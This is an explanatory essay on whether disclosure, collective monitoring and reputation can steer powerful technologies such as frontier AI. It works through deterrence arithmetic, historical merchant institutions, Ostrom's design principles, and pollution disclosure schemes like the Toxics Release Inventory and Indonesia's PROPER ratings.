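# Information power: whether collective monitoring and public information can steer powerful technologies

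## What it means to govern by information

Information power is the capacity to change an actor's conduct by making that conduct known to others who can respond. It may work even where no law compels the change. If the developer of a powerful technology skips a safety test, for example, a customer who finds out can buy elsewhere, an engineer can resign, an insurer can refuse cover, and a government that didn't know the test existed can start asking for the results. The actor whose conduct is made known, whether a company, a state or a laboratory, is the watched actor, and the people who receive the information and could act on it are the audience. The usual alternative is legal enforcement, meaning duties that the state backs with penalties such as fines, the loss of a licence, injunctions or prosecution. Writers disagree about whether information can replace legal enforcement or only make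 it work better, and some of the disagreement seems to come from people using the same words for different claims.

### The established names

"Information power" has no settled definition. Older terms overlap with it substantially, but each differs slightly in scope.

*The End of Secrecy* (Florini, 1998) uses the phrase "regulation by revelation" and credits the similar phrase "regulation by disclosure" to Wolfgang Reinicke, whose book of the same year was subtitled *Governing Without Government?* Florini defines secrecy as deliberately hiding one's actions and transparency as deliberately revealing them. These definitions don't cover cases where outsiders learn what an actor has chosen not to reveal. Florini recounts one such case from April 1986, when an American television network broadcast a private satellite's pictures of the wrecked Chernobyl nuclear plant while the Soviet government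 kept quiet about the accident. Information power includes both disclosure, which is information that the watched actor itself reports, by choice or under a duty, and independent observation, which is information that others gather without its cooperation.

"Targeted transparency" is a narrower term and a more exact one. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, use it for policies under which a government compels companies or agencies to disclose information in a standardized format so as to reduce a specific risk. Calorie counts on American restaurant menus are their opening example. For *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, a chapter of their 2007 book, the same three authors counted 133 final US federal rules of this type between 1996 and 2005, almost a quarter of them on financial disclosure and about 7 percent on the environment. In the United States, at least, the technique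 is ordinary policy. (Usage remains loose all the same: some scholars, as the law-review article *Targeted Transparency* (2021) notes, use "disclosure" and "transparency" interchangeably.)

The 2007 chapter separates these policies from right-to-know laws, which open existing government files to anyone who asks. Its account of those laws shows why the definition of information power has to mention others *who can respond*. The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gave any person a right to agency records. Fifteen years later, congressional auditors reported that businesses made 82 percent of the requests, the press made 9 percent, and individuals and public interest groups made 1 percent. Most of the businesses wanted to find out about other businesses. Hardly any citizens were using the files to learn what their government did or to change it.

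### A chain with five links

For information to change conduct, someone has to observe the conduct, someone has to verify the report by checking it against evidence the reporter does not control, and someone has to publish it, either to the world or to a chosen few. Then an audience has to respond, and the watched actor has to change course.

Suppose an AI company, Harrow, has promised to test every new model for skill at breaking into computer systems before its own engineers may use it. Harrow falls behind a rival and skips the test. The untested model could stay in use for any of five reasons. First, nobody outside the company may be able to tell, so Harrow faces no consequences. Second, an engineer may tell a journalist, but Harrow denies the story and no outsider can inspect the test records. Third, an auditor may see the records and confirm the story, but the audit contract gives Harrow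 a redaction right, a right to remove information from the published report, and Harrow removes the finding. Fourth, newspapers may report the finding, but customers care about price, investors care about growth, and no regulator has power over internal testing. Fifth, two large customers may leave, but Harrow's directors calculate that the weeks they gained on the rival are worth more than both accounts.

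The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances that each link holds, given that the earlier ones held. If each of the five links had an 80% chance, the chain would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are invented, but they show that anyone designing such an arrangement would gain almost nothing by spending money to perfect a strong link while another link was almost certain to fail. The audience also matters. Some audiences include gatekeepers, bodies whose refusal shuts the watched actor out of something it needs, such as a market, a port, insurance or computing power. One insurer cancelling Harrow's policy might have more effect than any number of annoyed readers.

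Weil and colleagues call the later part of this chain the "action cycle". People must see the new information, understand it and use it in their choices; the company must then notice the changed choices and respond in a way that serves the policy's aim. Buyers may not be interested, or may have no alternative. Companies may misread what buyers are doing, or improve the reported figure without changing the underlying practice. For instance, a hospital that must report only some aspects of patient safety may let the unreported risks grow or discourage high-risk patients from coming. Weil and colleagues say less about observation and verification, which is understandable because in most of their cases a law already requires the company to report the figures. Those early links matter much more when a developer has no duty to report.

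The last step in the chain, a change in the discloser's behavior, can come before the others. Some chemical companies cut their toxic pollution when they learned they would have to disclose it, before the press and the public had reacted, according to research that Weil and colleagues cite. Managers who expect a response may act to avoid it. This makes information power easier to exercise than the full chain suggests, but harder to detect, because the audience may never visibly do anything.

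### Three claims that sound alike

The boldest claim is that information *replaces* legal enforcement. Florini called regulation by revelation "a dynamic new alternative to the coercive power of states", and suggested that governments might stop setting reserve requirements for banks and require only that each bank tell the public how much it holds in reserve. The state would still compel disclosure in this example, so the claim has a weaker form, in which the law requires disclosure but doesn't regulate conduct, and a stronger form, in which there is no legal duty at all. Calorie labels are not evidence for the stronger form, because they are required by statute.

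Transparency is also proposed as a replacement for regulation simply because nothing else is available. Transformer's May 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI* argued that in the absence of binding regulation, transparency was "the only viable check" on AI companies. A reader could accept this argument and still think transparency a poor check.

Florini herself conceded points that weigh against replacing regulation with disclosure. She acknowledged that disclosure works only if it prompts action, and that it discourages misbehaviour without making it impossible. Weil and colleagues add that disclosure is unsuitable for some hazards. They suggest banning mercury in food, because with a label the danger would depend on how each buyer reacted.

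A more modest claim is that information *supplements* legal enforcement by adding public pressure to an existing duty. Indonesia's environmental agency, for example, graded factories by colour each year and published the grades, with blue for a factory that followed the existing regulations and red for one that did not yet. Florini lists this scheme among those with no legal limits on emissions behind them, but it fits better here because the grades depended on those regulations. Indonesia lacked effective state enforcement, which she describes as "virtually nonexistent", and public pressure was meant to get factories to meet the legal standard.

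Another claim is that governments need information to write good rules at all. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, call transparency about the models that companies use in-house "likely a prerequisite" for effective policy. Transformer cites a blunter version from the AI governance researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who held that deliberative regulation is impossible if the public and even many experts have no idea what companies are building. In both versions, legislators use the information to write a law, and the law constrains companies. So even if this claim is true, it isn't evidence that publicity can constrain them without law.

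The claims also need different evidence. The replacement claim would be supported if an actor changed course with no legal duty to do so and no credible threat of one. The supplementary claim would be supported if compliance with an existing rule rose once the results became public. The last claim would be supported if legislators wrote a rule, or wrote a better one, because of what had become public.

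It is easy to confuse these meanings. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), an opinion piece by a founding member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, calls for a "third way" between corporate self-regulation and state enforcement. Part of the Board's work does replace enforcement with information, because the Board issues recommendations that Meta may ignore, then tracks and publishes what Meta does about them. But the Board's decisions on individual cases bind Meta, and the piece wants other technology companies to accept outside bodies with binding authority too. Such authority is a private form of enforcement, so its results cannot be credited to publicity.

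### The third wave of pollution policy

The classic statement of the idea comes from environmental economics. Tietenberg (1998), in *Disclosure Strategies for Pollution Control*, reported that some people called disclosure the "third wave" of pollution control, after legal regulation and then market-based instruments.

Under legal regulation, an agency limits what a factory may emit and penalises it for exceeding the limit. Under a market instrument, the agency taxes each tonne or requires the owner to hold tradable permits, and the owner cuts emissions wherever cutting is cheaper than paying. Under disclosure, outsiders learn what the factory emits, perhaps from a public register like the American one for toxic chemicals, and the owner has to consider how neighbours, buyers and shareholders will respond. The government decides less in each case than in the one before. It fixes a quantity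 under regulation and often only a price under a market instrument. Under disclosure it fixes at most what people are to know, and the strength of the incentive depends on an audience whose interest it cannot control. Tietenberg's definition of disclosure covers private as well as public efforts to make information available, so the government need not be involved at all. His familiar examples from outside pollution control are forest certification and organic farming.

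Later writers describe disclosure as existing alongside older policy tools, although the word "wave" suggests that each approach replaced the one before. Weil and colleagues present targeted transparency as an option governments turn to when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. A paper by Mary Graham, one of Weil's two co-authors, places compelled disclosure beside the powers to set standards and to tax or subsidise. The wave metaphor gives a history of policy tools but leaves open whether the newest can do what the others do.

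### Why fast-moving technologies raise the question

Legislation takes time. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. He then convened a working group, received its final report in June 2025 and signed a much narrower bill, SB 53, that September. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Even a law in force can lag behind what it governs. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, imagine a system that its developer assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day through February. By March it may be a substantially different system, but the developer has not had to report any of the changes, because the developer decides which changes count as material and has judged each one too small.

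Regulators also know less than developers. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. Kwon and Casper find nothing comparable for AI systems that a company uses only internally. They describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts about a system's size and use to show that the law covers it, but has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

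The activity also crosses borders, where one government's penalties are hard to apply. New York's RAISE Act, for example, covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Published information has no such boundary. That was much of its appeal for Florini, who thought governments might do better at enforcing "diligent transparency" than at enforcing specific rules abroad. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that frontier AI has no single centre of control, and proposes several partly independent centres that monitor one another, each with its own means of influence.

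These weaknesses of law are a reason to examine governing by information, but they don't show that it would work better, because it may share them. Disclosure statutes must pass through the same slow legislatures, published test results become outdated as the system changes, and the public knows even less than the regulator.

### What outsiders cannot see at a frontier developer

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that train the most capable AI models of their time. Once they release a model, outsiders learn a fair amount about it as users report faults, researchers probe it, and rivals compare it with their own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now also commonly publish a "model card" or "system card" with the results of pre-release tests and basic facts about the model's training and limits.

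Much of the conduct that matters happens before a release or never leads to one. Training, the long computation that produces a model, takes place out of sight, and companies have a commercial reason to keep it that way. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of how a company divides its computing power could alert competitors to a new training run well before the resulting model appears.

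Internal use is even harder to observe. Companies use their own models to write code, run evaluations and generate training data for successor models. Kwon and Casper note that these systems often run with fewer safeguards than the public versions, sometimes as "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and with access to company code that customers don't get. Outsiders cannot reliably tell which systems are running, what they can do, or whether staff follow the stated safety rules. Anthropic's model Mythos was in wide use inside the company during the later stages of its development, which the public learned because Anthropic chose to mention it.

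Outsiders see only part of the test results, since the developer usually picks the tests, runs them and decides when to report. Transformer complained in 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI had issued no system card for GPT-4.1. For some weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety testing on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

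SB 53 and the RAISE Act both provide for large frontier developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they have assessed from internal use. The summaries are confidential and omit the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either statute for checking them against what goes on inside the company. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems, records and staff. The main attraction of using one is that they could provide the missing verification.

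## Working out whether exposure would change a developer's choice

Audits, inspections and embedded evaluators cost money and political effort, so it makes sense to ask first whether being found out would change a developer's mind. A rough calculation helps. Let B be the developer's gain from the forbidden act, p the chance that outsiders see the act and believe the report of it, r the chance that the audience then acts, and L the developer's loss if it does. Exposure deters the act when

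B < p × r × L

The right-hand side is the developer's expected loss, averaged over the times it gets caught and the times it doesn't. Of the five links, p covers observation, verification and publication, and r covers the audience's response. The remaining link, the developer changing course, follows if the inequality holds.

Suppose that Harrow, the invented company that is tempted to skip a safety test, would gain 100 by skipping it (in millions of dollars, say). Outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out and being believed. There is then a 40% chance that customers or insurers do anything about it, which would cost Harrow 400. The expected loss is 80, so Harrow skips the test. Better observation or a fine could change the answer:

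| Arrangement | Harrow's expected loss if it skips | Harrow's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, p = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 400 = 80 | Skips |
| Exposure, p = 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.4 × 400 = 112 | Tests |
| Fine of 100 without exposure, p = 0.5 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Skips |
| Exposure and fine, p = 0.5 | 0.5 × (160 + 100) = 130 | Tests |

With p at 0.5, neither exposure nor the fine is enough by itself, but the two together are. (The sums assume that a regulator levies the fine every time the act comes to light, which real regulators may not manage.)

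There is also a limit to how much better observation can deter. Since p can't exceed 1, Harrow's expected loss from exposure alone can't exceed 0.4 × 400 = 160. If skipping the test were worth 200, perhaps because Harrow would then launch before its rival, even perfect observation wouldn't deter it. Deterring Harrow would take an audience more likely to act, a bigger loss or a legal penalty.

Nobody can measure these quantities well. If reasonable people put p between 0.3 and 0.7, r between 0.2 and 0.6, and L between 200 and 600, the expected loss could be anything from 12 to 252. It is probably more useful to calculate how large L would have to be to change the decision. With p at 0.5 and r at 0.4, L would have to exceed 500 to outweigh a gain of 100, and someone who knows Harrow's customers may be able to say whether that is plausible. Harrow's own estimate is the one that matters, because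 a threat that its directors don't notice or don't believe won't deter them.

False accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose Harrow would face a damaging and widely believed accusation with probability 0.1 even if it were honest. With p at 0.7, testing would then lower the probability of that loss to 0.1 instead of zero. The deterrent falls from 112 to 0.6 × 160 = 96, and Harrow skips the test after all. Verifying accusations therefore helps deter developers from skipping tests, as well as protecting innocent ones.

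### How repeated dealing creates the loss

An audience can impose L just by refusing to deal with the actor again. Suppose a customer brings Harrow a profit of 1 each year, and Harrow values each year's profit at a fraction δ (delta) of the previous year's. Losing the customer from next year onwards costs Harrow δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). The loss is 9 if δ is 0.9 and 1 if δ is 0.5. Frequent dealing raises δ, and doubt about whether the actor will still be in business lowers it.

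*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how information could create such a loss without a state to enforce contracts. The model is set at the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, where merchants sometimes promised goods for later delivery and might never return. Two merchants who deal honestly earn 1 each. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, while the partner loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

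Honest trade can survive even among merchants who never meet twice, provided that each knows how his current partner behaved last time. If a merchant cheats, his next partner punishes him. If α is 2 and β is 1, this works whenever δ is at least 0.5. But if the payoffs are the same and the merchants know nothing about each other's past, all of them cheat at every opportunity, however much they value the future.

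Telling every merchant about every trade would be ruinously expensive, so the model has a record-keeper, the "law merchant", who also judges disputes. Each round of trade goes as follows:

1. Before dealing, each merchant may pay a fee Q to ask the record-keeper whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two merchants trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant who has been cheated may complain, at a cost C, but only if he made the enquiry first.
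4. The record-keeper establishes the truth and awards damages J to an honest merchant whose partner cheated.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force him to pay.
6. The record-keeper adds any unpaid judgment to a permanent record.

Merchants refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. Honest trade holds up if

(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C)

where f(J) is what it costs the cheat to pay damages of J, including whatever value disappears in the transfer. The left-hand side is the future trade, after fees, that a cheat loses if he doesn't pay. It has to be at least as large as the cost of paying, or he will walk away. Paying has to cost him at least the α − 1 that he gained by cheating. And the damages have to cover the victim's cost of complaining, because otherwise victims would keep quiet and the record-keeper would never hear of the cheating.

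Milgrom and colleagues show that this can work under surprisingly bad conditions. In their most demanding example, a merchant earns 7 by cheating and 1 by being honest. The fee takes a third of an honest merchant's profit, complaining costs the victim 3, and half of any penalty is lost before it reaches the victim. A penalty of 6 cancels the cheat's extra gain and leaves the victim with 3, which just covers the cost of complaining. When δ is 0.9, the cheat's future trade is worth two-thirds of 9, or 6, so he pays the penalty to keep it.

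In the deterrence condition, p and r are both practically 1 here, because the record-keeper never makes a mistake, every victim complains, and every merchant makes enquiries and acts on the answer. Much of this follows from the rule that only those who enquired may complain. Merchants enquire to protect themselves, and a boycott results as a by-product. Few modern audiences have such a direct reason to enquire.

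A dishonest record-keeper could also threaten to report a false unpaid judgment unless an innocent merchant pays a bribe. In the model, a merchant who pays once expects to pay forever, so he refuses and stays away for that round, and the record-keeper loses the fee. This defence works only if the future trade is worth at least α − Q, which is what a merchant could make by paying a tiny bribe, cheating once and giving up on the fairs. An honest record-keeper is a little harder to sustain than honest merchants. In the demanding example, α − Q is about 6.7 and the future trade is worth only 6, so the defence fails unless δ rises to about 0.91.

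Milgrom and colleagues thought the hardest bribe to prevent would be one from a merchant who really has an unpaid judgment against him and wants it hidden. Both sides gain from that deal, so neither has a reason to report it. An assessor whose income depends on the company it assesses faces much the same temptation.

The history behind the model is in serious doubt. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, examined the historical evidence and concluded that "there were no private judges." The counts of Champagne ran a system of public courts and appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, levy fines and imprison people. Towns and religious houses had their own courts. Exclusion from the fairs was a real sanction, but the ruler controlled it. When people from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed some Italian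 merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the victims received compensation.

Edwards and Ogilvie accept that informal reputation almost certainly mattered too, and their objection doesn't affect the model's logic. But the fairs don't prove that information once replaced legal enforcement, as some economists have argued they do. It looks more like public officials both judged disputes and controlled access to the fairs. Even Milgrom and colleagues argued that states eventually took over enforcement because they were cheaper. Once a court can seize a cheat's property, merchants no longer need to pay to stay informed about one another.

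### Communities that watch their own members

A close-knit group might manage without a record-keeper. The best-known candidate is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They relied on agents in distant ports, who could easily steal the goods or lie about the price they had fetched. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, defends his long-standing view that fear for their reputation kept these agents honest, because an agent who cheated one merchant stood to lose the business of the others too.

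Greif's evidence comes largely from letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue. One concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with him, and Abūn complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. He eventually cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, a review of Greif's book, describes a similar complaint from a trader called Sumhun ben Da'ud, whose associate in Egypt hadn't paid two of his creditors as he had asked. The creditors had written to people all around the Mediterranean condemning Sumhun. If both men's accounts are right, the network punished people quickly and widely, but sometimes wrongly.

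Edwards and Ogilvie dispute this case as well. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* they argue that none of Greif's examples shows an exclusive coalition with a clear membership, and that the traders combined reputation with the courts much as European merchants did. Greif replies that he never denied the use of courts. By his count, the sources his critics cite contain only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. He also says that the courts made misconduct public. His critics answer that the surviving documents are too unrepresentative to measure how much the courts mattered. On either account, the Maghribis are weak evidence that reputation can work entirely without law, though Greif has a reasonable case that merchants relied mainly on reputation to keep their agents honest.

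A collective boycott of this kind works only if news travels between members and they believe it. Replacing a disgraced agent must also be cheap, or merchants he never cheated would lose money by dropping him. The agent must also have nowhere else to go. Milgrom and colleagues noticed the same problem with rival fairs, where a merchant could cheat once at a small fair and go back to Champagne with his reputation intact.

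The political economist Elinor Ostrom found self-monitoring communities in a different setting, among people who share a fishery, an irrigation system or another resource that overuse would ruin. Many of these users were not trapped in overuse, although the ecologist Garrett Hardin held that they were, and Ostrom contrasts her approach with his in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*. She looked for features common to the arrangements that had lasted, and a table of them, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, includes one on monitoring. The monitors actively check both the resource and the users' behaviour, and are either users themselves or at least partly accountable to them.

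This resembles the law merchant in that the people who need the information have power over whoever supplies it. Other features on the list make the monitoring useful. Everyone knows who has the right to take what, most of those affected can help to change the rules, and penalties start small and grow with the offence. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, failed cases usually lack these features. This is only a correlation, so communities that were already cooperating may have found monitoring easier to set up.

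A fishery also has advantages that frontier AI may not have. A fisherman can often see a neighbour's boat, and his livelihood suffers if the neighbour takes too much. A fishery can safely rely on small penalties when one excessive catch does little damage. Ostrom's findings support the claim that people can monitor one another without a central authority, but those findings depend on users who can see overuse, are harmed by it, and will still be neighbours next year.

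### Assurance problems and prisoner's dilemmas

So far exposure has worked through punishment, but information can sometimes change conduct without it, if each side would hold back as long as it knew the others were doing so. Whether they would depends on their preferences, which a table of payoffs can show. Harrow and its rival each decide whether to run a slow safety test. The first number in each cell is Harrow's payoff and the second is the rival's.

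**Assurance problem**

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Harrow tests** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Harrow skips** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Harrow tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Harrow skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the assurance problem, Harrow prefers to test if the rival tests (4 against 3) and to skip if the rival skips (1 against 0), so its choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to test. If it puts that chance at x, testing is worth 4x to Harrow and skipping is worth 3x + (1 − x), or 2x + 1, so Harrow tests whenever x is above one half. An inspector who raised Harrow's estimate of that chance from 40% to 90% would lead it to test without threatening anyone. A similar report about Harrow would reassure the rival.

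In the prisoner's dilemma, testing is worth 3x and skipping is worth 3x + 1. Skipping is better by exactly 1 whatever Harrow believes about its rival, so even perfect knowledge of the rival's plans makes no difference. Both companies skip and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested. Changing this outcome requires changing the payoffs, for instance by attaching an expected loss of more than 1 to skipping. The deterrence condition then applies again, and it requires either a law or an audience that will punish. The merchants at the fairs faced a prisoner's dilemma in every trade, and information helped them only because they had future trades to lose.

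So it matters a great deal which table describes real developers, and outsiders can't settle it by asking. A company in a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to say that it would gladly hold back if only the others did, since saying so costs nothing and may persuade the others. A better test would be whether it accepts inspection on terms that would expose it if it broke its word. Even that isn't conclusive, because the payoffs may change as the technology does. A company that would happily match its rivals' caution while the prize is modest may prefer to defect once it thinks the next model will win the market. (Information can also backfire, since in some models of a technology race, learning how close a rival is makes each side hurry.)

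### Why it matters that everyone knows that everyone knows

Audiences have an assurance problem too. If one customer leaves Harrow, it has to find another supplier and may gain nothing, but if twenty leave together, they may force a change. If each customer will leave only if others do, the chance r that the audience acts depends on whether its members expect each other to leave.

Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, explains why telling each of them the facts may not be enough. In his example, two colleagues are on a crowded bus when an acquaintance on the pavement calls out to them to come for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. If both hear the call but neither can see whether the other heard it, both may stay on the bus. Even if one sees the other look up, he may stay, because he isn't sure that his colleague knows he heard it too. They need common knowledge, which means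 that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. They have it if they catch each other's eye as the acquaintance calls.

This difference matters to anyone publishing or hiding information. The Egyptian government held the price of bread constant for nearly thirty years, and when President Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots followed. After that, Chwe reports, the authorities gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaves had shrunk, but they couldn't tell how many others had noticed, as they could with a public price rise. A company that weakened its safety practices a little at a time might escape a collective response in the same way, even if each change was visible to somebody.

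People can also be badly wrong about what others think. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% believed that most white people in their area did. Harrow's customers might likewise each be privately alarmed by a missing safety test but assume that the others don't mind. A front-page story, or a letter that listed all twenty recipients, might correct that mistake, but a separate confidential letter to each customer would not. Publishing the same facts more openly can raise r as well as p in the deterrence condition.

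Common knowledge makes a joint response possible but doesn't guarantee it. Customers who all know that the others know may still all stay, because staying makes sense for each of them if they expect the rest to stay. Somebody may have to propose a date or a demand to coordinate them. Publicity won't help if each customer would rather keep using the product while the others make the sacrifice, because then the audience is in a prisoner's dilemma too. Chwe observes that even a group that means to solve such a dilemma by punishing free-riders must first get people to join in the punishing, which most will do only if others will.

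### Where the condition fails

The loss L depends on the actor still needing its audience in the future. If two parties know which deal will be their last, neither loses future business by cheating in it. Each then expects the other to cheat in the last deal whatever happens, so neither gains by behaving well in the deal before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. Real relationships seldom have such a definite end, but a company about to close, or an executive about to leave, may come close. The problem is worse when a single move could free the actor from needing its audience. If an untested model would put Harrow so far ahead that its customers had no real alternative, B might rise to 500, while r might fall to 0.1 and L to 200. Even with certain detection, the expected loss would be 20, far less than B.

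Irreversible harm is a separate difficulty. The inequality leaves out damage to other people, so Harrow would make the same choice whether skipping the test might do the public ten dollars of damage or destroy a city. Deterrence also sometimes fails even when the sums favour it, because directors miscalculate. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of going ahead anyway, the chance that at least one did so would be about 64%. For many kinds of pollution that may be tolerable, since exposure after the first lapse can discourage a second. Where even one lapse would be unacceptable, outsiders have to learn of the preparations, and a gatekeeper or government has to be able to stop the act beforehand.

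A company also can't lose more than it has. If Harrow is worth only 150, a response that would have cost a richer company 400 costs it 150, and with p at 0.5 and r at 0.4 the expected loss drops to 30. Adding the fine of 100 is no longer enough to deter Harrow. When the act comes to light, Harrow loses 150 if the audience responds and 100 if it doesn't, so its expected loss is 0.5 × (0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 100) = 60, well below the gain of 100. Legal enforcement therefore has the same weakness as publicity, unless the law can hold directors personally liable or require insurance in advance. A struggling company may also discount the future heavily. If it values next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's but has only an even chance of surviving the year, its effective δ is 0.45, and future business that would have been worth 9 to a secure company is worth about 0.8.

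The audience may be too scattered to act. Each member bears the full burden of finding out and switching, while any improvement in the developer's conduct benefits everybody. Milgrom and colleagues describe keeping informed about cheats as a public good, and their record-keeper solved the problem only because a merchant who hadn't made enquiries could expect his next partner to cheat him. By contrast, someone who doesn't read a developer's safety report will probably get the same service at the same price as someone who does.

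## Choosing what must be disclosed

Few people have a private reason to read a safety report, so its content and ease of use matter a lot. The writers of a disclosure rule must decide what the monitored actor has to count, in what unit, and what the audience will see. If a rule makes Harrow report how many safety tests it ran, Harrow can split one test into ten. If Harrow must instead report the share of tests that its model passed, it can pick easier ones. A grade from an outside body would be harder to inflate, but its accuracy would depend on the evidence the grader could get. Older disclosure schemes ran into all of these problems.

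### Pounds of toxic chemicals

Admirers of disclosure usually start with the Toxics Release Inventory, the American register of chemical pollution. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant?*, a 2002 Brookings commentary, explains that manufacturers must report their toxic releases for each chemical at each factory. The requirement covers firms that handle large quantities of listed chemicals, according to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the *California Law Review*. They report once a year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures. The programme sets no limit on what a factory may release. Reporting is cheap; the EPA estimated in 2002 that each report cost a firm about $1,100 and just under 20 hours.

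Much of the design kept the burden on manufacturers low. They could estimate their releases instead of installing monitors. They reported how many pounds of each chemical they released, but not how poisonous it was or how many people were exposed to it. The public got the figures more than a year late. The requirement didn't cover cars, trucks, buses and small businesses, which Brookings describes as the largest sources of toxic air pollution, and Congress never gave the EPA the resources to make sure reports were accurate or complete.

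The results looked impressive all the same. Reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, and by 58% between 1988 and 2005.

Two studies seemed to explain why. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, ran an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return that the wider market's movement would have predicted:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

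Here α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market. If a share normally matches the market, and the market rises by 1% while the share rises by 0.6%, the abnormal return is −0.4%. Hamilton found that companies in the inventory had significant negative abnormal returns on the day the first figures came out, losing an average of $4.1 million in stock value. In 1997, Konar and Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later made larger cuts in their reported emissions.

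*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* accepts that share prices fell, which several later studies confirmed, but notes that the falls were short-lived. A brief dip may cost a company less than new pollution-control equipment. The second study has a different weakness, because it measures outcomes with figures that companies calculate themselves. Follow-up studies found that companies that appeared to cut emissions had mostly changed how they reported them, or had moved waste from their own sites to someone else's. Early checks also suggested that true releases could be up to 2.5 times the reported figure.

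Under-reporting distorts the trend only if the share of releases that companies report changes. If every company always reported 40% of its releases, a 46% fall in reported releases would still mean a 46% fall in actual releases. But a plant that releases 100,000 pounds every year would report a fall of half if a new formula for calculating releases lowered its figure from 80,000 pounds to 40,000.

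Measuring releases in pounds can mislead even if every report is accurate. A factory that replaces 100,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 1,000 pounds of a chemical 500 times as toxic cuts its releases by 99% but, by a rough measure, increases the hazard fivefold. If the new chemical isn't on the list, the reported figure falls to zero. Brookings warned that the inventory encouraged such substitutions and rewarded large cuts in fairly safe chemicals more than small cuts in very dangerous ones.

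*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* concludes that the inventory is not causing firms to reduce pollution, which is probably a stronger claim than its own evidence supports. It cites research that found very different effects across industries, and better results where residents were more engaged with environmental issues. It also reports that some companies changed their behaviour in the early years, apparently because they had never before had to add up their own releases. Still, the headline percentages don't prove that disclosure works, because they don't show how much pollution really fell and companies had more reason to manage them than any other figure.

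### Five colours for factories

Indonesia's environmental agency, BAPEDAL, made nearly the opposite choices in PROPER, which graded factories by colour. Afsah, Laplante and Wheeler (1997), in *Regulation in the Information Age*, explain that the agency wanted a rating that ordinary people would understand, that separated legal from illegal polluters, and that gave companies a reason to do better than the law required. Numerical scores on many dimensions would have confused people without telling them much more.

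| Colour | What it meant | Plants, June 1995 | Plants, December 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Green standard, plus similar control of air pollution and hazardous waste, and extensive use of clean technology | 0 | 0 |
| Green | Pollution well below the legal limit, with good maintenance and accurate records | 5 | 4 |
| Blue | Just enough effort to meet the standard | 61 | 72 |
| Red | Some effort, but not enough to comply | 115 | 108 |
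| Black | No effort, and serious damage | 6 | 3 |

The agency began with water pollution because it had little information on air pollution or hazardous waste. It combined data from a river clean-up programme, its own enforcement work and the plants' reports, sent selected polluters a questionnaire, and inspected sites to check the answers. An advisory board and the environment minister reviewed the ratings, and the president received them before the press did. So a plant couldn't improve its colour rating just by changing a formula, although the rating still relied partly on the plant's own reports.

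BAPEDAL also warned polluters before naming them. In June 1995 it named the five Green plants and published only the number of plants with each of the other ratings. It told the Red and Black plants their ratings privately and gave them until December to improve. Over those six months, the number of plants that met the legal standard rose from 66 (35%) to 76 (41%) out of 187, and half of the Black plants improved their ratings.

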